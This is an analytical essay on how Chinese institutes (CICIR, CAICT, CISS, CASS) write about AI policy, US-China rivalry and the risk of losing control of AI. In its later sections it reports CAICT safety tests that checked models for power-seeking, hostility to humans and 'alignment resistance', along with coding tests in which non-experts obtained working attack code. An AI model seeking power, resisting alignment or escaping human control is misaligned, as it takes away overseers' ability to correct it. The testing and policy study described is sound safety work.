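Li Yan of the technology institute commented on AI rivalry in English and in Chinese within about a week in 2026, so the two sets of remarks can be roughly compared. The English remarks appeared in People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026), a state media article about American attacks on China's AI industry. She said some Americans exaggerate the threat from Chinese AI to justify containment and rally allies. She then called for more exchanges on AI, guided by a "constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability", the phrase Xi and President Trump had adopted in May.

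Li Yan's Chinese remarks come from Jia (2026), *国际｜从芯片到规则，美国想把全球AI生态“一口吃下”*, a short video report from the World Peace Forum in Beijing. She proposed comparing AI powers on five "chains": technology, capital, resources, production and supply, and governance. She argued that Washington wants to control standards and rules as well as chips and computing power, so that it can turn a technical lead into institutional power.

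Both versions make the same complaint about the United States, but the Chinese one includes an analytical tool that a colleague could use or dispute, while the English one includes diplomatic language. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the Chinese source is a reporter's summary of a few sentences, which may have left out any call for cooperation, and because Li was speaking at an international forum.

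The English commentary can add little to official statements. On distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, readers would have learned more about China's position from the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson. The *People's Daily Online* article mentions that Anthropic had accused Chinese firms of obtaining its data "illegally", but Li's quoted remarks don't discuss the accusation. The ministry addressed such accusations in September, after American agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. Chen Qingrui and Li Xuanmin (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, reported the ministry's answer that distillation is a common and neutral technique, and its threat to retaliate against any sanctions.

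### A test for separating the two

A reader can get some way with four steps.

1. Set aside any phrase that Xi, a ministry or the minister has already used. It shows what an author is allowed to say.
2. Look for a proposal specific enough for an official to accept or refuse.
3. Look for admissions of Chinese weakness, and ask whether they support something leaders already want.
4. Compare the text with what the same author or institute wrote before, and check whether officials changed their wording first.

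The second step picks out the December 2024 essay's advice on AI and weapons of mass destruction, and Fu Xiaoqiang's suggestion that two party commissions coordinate more closely. It picks out very little from the English articles. Li Zheng's idea of sorting the agenda for talks by time horizon comes closest to qualifying.

Chinese leaders admit weakness quite often, so an admission is more informative when it is awkward for policy. Li Zheng makes such an admission by implying that China, like everyone else, puts the benefits of AI ahead of binding rules. When Xi spoke of "weak points", by contrast, he was arguing for self-reliance. Liu's *AI, data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure, state security chief warns* reports that Chen Yixin wrote in 2023 that the "biggest hidden risk" was the vulnerability of China's critical information infrastructure. As the security minister,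 Chen was also making a case for more security.

Li Zheng's growing attention to loss of control is an ambiguous result for the fourth step. Between his two articles, China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative, which referred to "unpredictable risks", and signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. He may have changed his mind, or it may have become easier for him to say what he already thought.

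### What a departure can mean

When a CICIR author says something that officials have not, analysts have to work out why. Grünberg and Stec faced this problem with Chinese scholars who criticised Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and offered three explanations. The scholar may be brave. Beijing may tolerate the criticism because it is useful, for instance by encouraging Europeans to hope for a split between China and Russia. Or the state may have arranged it, so that a friendly critic gains credibility to use on other issues.

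All three look the same from abroad, because in each case the article appears and nobody punishes the author. Grünberg and Stec suggest checking the article's language and platform, since a text in a foreign language or on a foreign platform is more likely to be deliberate messaging, though this doesn't settle any single case.

CICIR could also depart from the official message to test foreign reactions to a policy idea. The study describes how the Center for China and Globalization, a nominally private think tank, runs such tests without committing Beijing. If other institutes and then officials take up an idea, it was probably more than one person's opinion, but by then it has lost much of its value as an early warning.

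The test also misses whatever authors leave out. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) quoted the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd as saying that the two sides had agreed to it in principle in May. Neither of the English pieces from June mentions the channel. Their authors may not have known about it, or may have thought it unwise to write about.

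### Persuasion or evidence

The case for reading CICIR's English commentary as persuasion is strong. Chinese think tanks have orders to promote China's position abroad, and these articles do so at convenient moments, such as after a summit. They also reach much the same conclusions from different premises. In 2025 two CICIR researchers told Americans that their lead in AI was slipping, and in 2026 a colleague told them that it amounted to a near-monopoly. The first claim suggests that American restrictions are futile and the second that they are unjust, so both support lifting them.

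The premises are still informative. If CICIR went from publicly describing the American lead as shaky to describing it as dangerous within a year, its researchers' view of the gap probably changed too, and the release of Mythos is an obvious possible cause. People trying to persuade choose arguments they expect to work, so the articles also show what CICIR's writers think will persuade American readers.

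The warning that a blockade would gravely threaten China's security is the best evidence that the author was not writing only to get export controls lifted. Someone with only that aim would have left it out, because American supporters of the controls will read it as proof that they work. To readers in Beijing, the warning is a routine argument for self-reliance.

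## CICIR compared with three other Chinese institutes that write on AI

Three other Beijing institutes that write on AI help show how much a CICIR essay reveals about Chinese policy. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, tests AI models and helps to set standards. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) holds regular talks with American experts. At the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a legal scholar leads a team that has written a model AI law.

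| | CICIR | CAICT | CISS | CASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Ministry of State Security | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Tsinghua University | State Council |
| Work on AI | Essays on security and on rivalry with the United States | White papers, model tests, standards | Dialogues, glossaries, policy essays | Model law, legal essays |
| Route into policy | Internal reports to leaders | Technical support for regulators | Advice to officials, personal ties | Proposals to lawmakers |
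| Contact with foreigners | Visits, commentary in English | China's AI safety association | Regular talks with American and European experts | Conferences, translated drafts |
| What a text is good evidence of | Security arguments that an author may make in public | What regulators can test and what they may put first | What Chinese experts will discuss with Americans | Legal options that scholars want lawmakers to consider |

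### CAICT and the companies

Of the four, CAICT works closest to the officials who regulate AI. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026) explained that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leads on binding rules. The industry ministry co-signs the rules and does much of the technical work behind them, partly through CAICT.

CAICT also manages the AI Industry Alliance, a group of companies and universities. In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, endorsed the alliance's AI Safety Commitments. They promised to fund safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, let outsiders see more of their work and research the safety of advanced systems. According to Concordia AI, CAICT then asked the firms to report by 15 March 2025 on how they had organised their safety teams and what data they used for testing.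 It pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's risk frameworks as examples.

The commitments are not binding, and they put less emphasis on defining when a risk becomes critical than the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which only three Chinese firms signed. But CAICT can at least ask Huawei what it has done, while CICIR's essays come with no such follow-up.

CAICT's reports are also closer to official opinion than readers might expect from a think tank. Jeffrey Ding translated the first half of one in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The report's four authors come from CAICT, the alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. They follow foreign research closely, citing Stanford's AI Index and a German study of how users bypass models' safeguards. One of their weaker examples is KawaiiGPT, a hacking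 tool that anyone can install in minutes, which they treat as a sign of how open-source software lowers the barrier to misuse. Ding quotes an analysis that found such tools technically underwhelming.

### CISS and its talks with Americans

CISS dates from November 2018. Its best-known AI project is a Track 2 dialogue with the Brookings Institution in Washington, in which non-officials discuss matters their governments care about. The talks began in October 2019. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), Xiao, Sun and colleagues count 14 rounds. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024), the teams met quietly in neutral countries, and two private foundations funded the talks. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, heads the American side, according to Xu (2025).

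Much of the recent work has been on defining terms. In Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each wrote its own definitions for nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS. In Dubai that November, they worked through scenarios to sort risks into tiers, according to Tsinghua CISS's notice on the 13th round (2025). They were still clarifying what "loss of control" meant in Munich in February 2026, according to its notice on the 14th round (2026).

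Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, gives this circle much of its standing. In 2020 she and John Allen wrote an article arguing that China and the United States could reduce the risks from AI together. She is also honorary chair of a sister institute at Tsinghua, the Institute for AI International Governance, which shares many staff with CISS. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026 she urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. She has been out of the foreign ministry for years, so foreigners can regard her as well connected but not as a government spokesperson.

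The published accounts of the dialogue list topics and report that understanding improved, but they leave out who disagreed with whom, which would interest an outsider most. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, writes that many experts on both sides share similar concerns about where AI is heading. She is well placed to judge, but people who spend a weekend in Dubai discussing AI risk are more worried about it than most of their colleagues.

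The talks are better evidence of which proposals Chinese experts consider realistic. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that on 12 May 2026, a day before President Trump's visit to China began, Xiao called for narrow cooperation, including ways for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. In September the governments agreed to open such a channel. Xiao's article looks like a good early sign, and it was more specific on this point than CICIR's English commentary from the same period. But Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed something similar two days later, so the idea was already circulating, and Xiao may have known what officials were planning.

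### CASS and the model law

Zhou Hui, deputy director of the office for internet and information law at CASS's Institute of Law, leads the model law project. His team published version 1.0 in August 2023, version 2.0 in April 2024 and version 3.0 in March 2025. The law firm Akin Gump also recorded a minor update in *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023).

The draft relies mainly on a "negative list" of AI products that companies would need a government permit to develop or offer. They would only have to register other products. A new National AI Office would draw up the list, but the first version doesn't say what would go on it, so the system could be strict or loose. Version 3.0 kept the permits and added protection for whistleblowers, ethics reviews in public bodies and limits on companies' copyright liability, according to *AI Safety in China #20*.

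Scholars wrote this text, but foreign readers can easily mistake it for a bill. DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) of the first version has 70-odd numbered articles, fines of up to 50 million yuan or 4 percent of revenue, and a blank for the effective date. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, would have to produce and pass the real law. It put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

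Graham Webster recalled in Webster and Zhou's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the first version, that a government office had earlier asked a CASS team to work on a law to protect personal information. The team finished a draft in 2005, but the effort then stalled for years. Little of that draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

The AI draft may do better. Government advisers on AI legislation helped write its second version, as MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) noted. But another group of scholars has written a competing draft, and Zhou Hui himself accepts that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law now.

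### How seriously each institute takes loss of control

CAICT's view on loss of human control is the easiest to identify because it has ranked this risk against others. In a 58-page report of 24 November 2025, it set priorities by how much harm a risk could do, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. It gave loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most tasks) a "medium-low priority", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. CAICT thought the harm would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term. It rated chatbot data leaks higher, at medium. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

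This is probably the report that Ding translated, since both are CAICT reports on AI safety from late 2025, but the two descriptions differ. Concordia describes "alignment resistance" and self-awareness as frontier risks, while Ding found "value alignment lapses" under "unknown risks". Concordia reports safety tests of 15 coding models, and Ding reports tests of how often 15 models make things up. A long report could contain all of this. Ding's takeaways don't mention the ranking, so for now the only source for it is Concordia's summary.

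CAICT's interest in AI escaping human control has risen and fallen. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of excerpts from an earlier white paper lists risks to networks, data, algorithms, information, society and national security, but has no category for loss of control. The paper calls for "secure and controllable" technology, but the phrase there refers to self-reliance. By 2023 CAICT was listing loss of control among the risks of large models. Its April 2024 safety tests checked whether models appealed for power or showed hostility to humanity. Ding noted that its quarterly update a year later covered only made-up answers.

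CAICT has put more effort into testing what harm people can already do with AI. In the 2025 coding tests, non-experts got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real damage without changes. Concordia was surprised that the report left out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which CAICT's president had called important. CICIR had asked for safeguards in those same fields in a December 2024 essay.

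CASS's first model law required only providers of products on the unwritten negative list to ensure that people could take over an AI system at any time while it ran automatically. It also let the regulator order a company to suspend activities that might cause harm. In a long essay in late 2025, Zhou Hui went further and proposed a "safety valve" that would let the State Council, China's cabinet, temporarily halt the development or use of specific high-risk AI technologies. He cited scientists' warnings that superintelligent systems might threaten human survival. The safety valve is the most drastic remedy proposed at any of the four institutes, but it was not the essay's main subject, and Zhou wanted strict conditions on its use.

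Other CASS researchers may not share his concern. Zhao Hai, who works on international politics there, called in January 2026 for China and the United States to restart their official AI dialogue. Concordia's short account of his remarks doesn't mention loss of control.

Tsinghua's CISS has done the most to define "loss of control." Li Qiang, a military law scholar in its glossary group, proposed in December 2025 that an AI system is out of control when it does not operate according to the goals people intended, or when people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. The first half of that definition would cover many ordinary malfunctions. His paper, which CISS published, also treats it as loss of control when terrorists use AI to learn how to make weapons of mass destruction, a category he took from an official Chinese safety framework. Most people who write about AI safety in English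 would call that misuse. Chinese and American experts who agree that loss of control is dangerous may therefore mean different things by the term.

CISS's researchers give loss of control different weights. Sun Chenghao puts it first in his list of technical risks that the two countries share. Xiao mentions it as a topic of the dialogue, but says cyberattacks and biological misuse deserve particular attention. Her *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026) warns more generally of "systemic, or even existential, risk". Xue Lan, who runs the sister institute at Tsinghua, called loss of control the most concerning kind of AI risk in an interview with Pekingnology. His view could easily be mistaken for that of a CISS researcher.

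CICIR left the scenario out of its December 2024 essay, but CICIR researchers have since warned about it. The May 2026 essay draws on the International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Xiao relies on the same report. CICIR researchers also joined a CISS forum on AI and security in January 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts Forum on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2026). Because of this shared source and contact, any similarity between CICIR's and CISS's views on loss of control is weaker evidence than if the two institutes had reached the same view separately.

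CAICT's ranking probably deserves the most weight, because it is easy to warn about a risk, while ranking risks requires putting some ahead of others. But CAICT's ministry promotes the AI industry and has reason to play down distant risks. The ranking is also a year old. CAICT judged loss of control unlikely before Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed Chinese analysts in spring 2026, and may judge differently now.

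Much of this evidence reached English readers through Concordia AI, which organised the translation of the first model law and summarised Zhou's essay, the CAICT report and CICIR's texts. It also worked with CAICT in 2024 to collect examples of good safety practice. Concordia's report of CAICT's low ranking is more credible because Concordia is interested in extreme risks.

### Whom foreign analysts recommend

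Lists of useful Chinese contacts on AI rarely include CICIR. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024) identified bodies that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes, the government-backed organisations that test advanced models. It recommended CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the standards committee TC260 and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, and described CISS as potentially useful but not mainly concerned with AI. Its full summary does not include CICIR or CASS.

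The selection method explains much of this. To qualify, a body needed close links to the government and had to do technical research, set standards or promote cooperation on AI safety. CICIR easily meets the first requirement, but its published AI work is mostly essays. The reviewers also started from English-language sources that contain little about CICIR, including Concordia's reports and Sheehan's articles. Their list is a good guide to which bodies test models, but it was not meant to show which ones advise Chinese leaders on security.

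In 2026, after the two governments agreed to start an official AI dialogue, Sheehan recommended ministries and agencies for it: the internet regulator for talks on testing models; the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planner, for AI policy as a whole; and the foreign ministry for international governance. He mentions CAICT as part of the industry ministry's technical support. He doesn't discuss CICIR, CISS or CASS in his written assessments.

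He also points to a problem with any such list. The Chinese who are best placed to talk to Americans often have little power, and those with power often have little experience of foreigners or little wish to meet them. CISS fits the first description well. The problem may apply to CICIR too. Its researchers meet foreigners and its parent ministry is powerful, but the researchers don't necessarily have a say in what the ministry does.

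### Whether CICIR matters for AI policy

Someone who wants to know what rules Chinese AI companies will face next year can reasonably ignore CICIR. The internet regulator writes most of the rules, TC260 turns them into standards and CAICT tests products. CAICT and Tsinghua are founding members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, but CICIR is not. The affiliations listed for CAICT's authors include a security ministry, but it is the police ministry, not CICIR's parent ministry.

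Foreign analysts have more reason to read CICIR when AI is a question of foreign policy. According to Sheehan, China's delegation to the first official AI dialogue with the United States, in May 2024, included the party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission. That commission grew out of the leading group that Shambaugh described in 2002 as CICIR's main customer. CICIR's analysts have no part in regulating AI at home, but if that relationship has lasted, they may be advising people who help decide what China says to Washington about it.

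Sheehan also lists the MSS among the bodies relevant to AI because it helps test for cyber vulnerabilities, which gives the ministry a practical interest in what advanced models can do. This strengthens the case for CICIR less than it seems to, because technical units elsewhere in the ministry probably do the testing.

CISS scholars also write about American AI policy, CICIR's strongest subject. They meet former American officials regularly and make more detailed proposals than CICIR does, so CISS is usually the better source for an informed Chinese view of what the two countries could agree on. CICIR's advantage is that its authors work for the security services and write for them in private, so their public arguments are more likely to resemble what security officials are reading about the United States.
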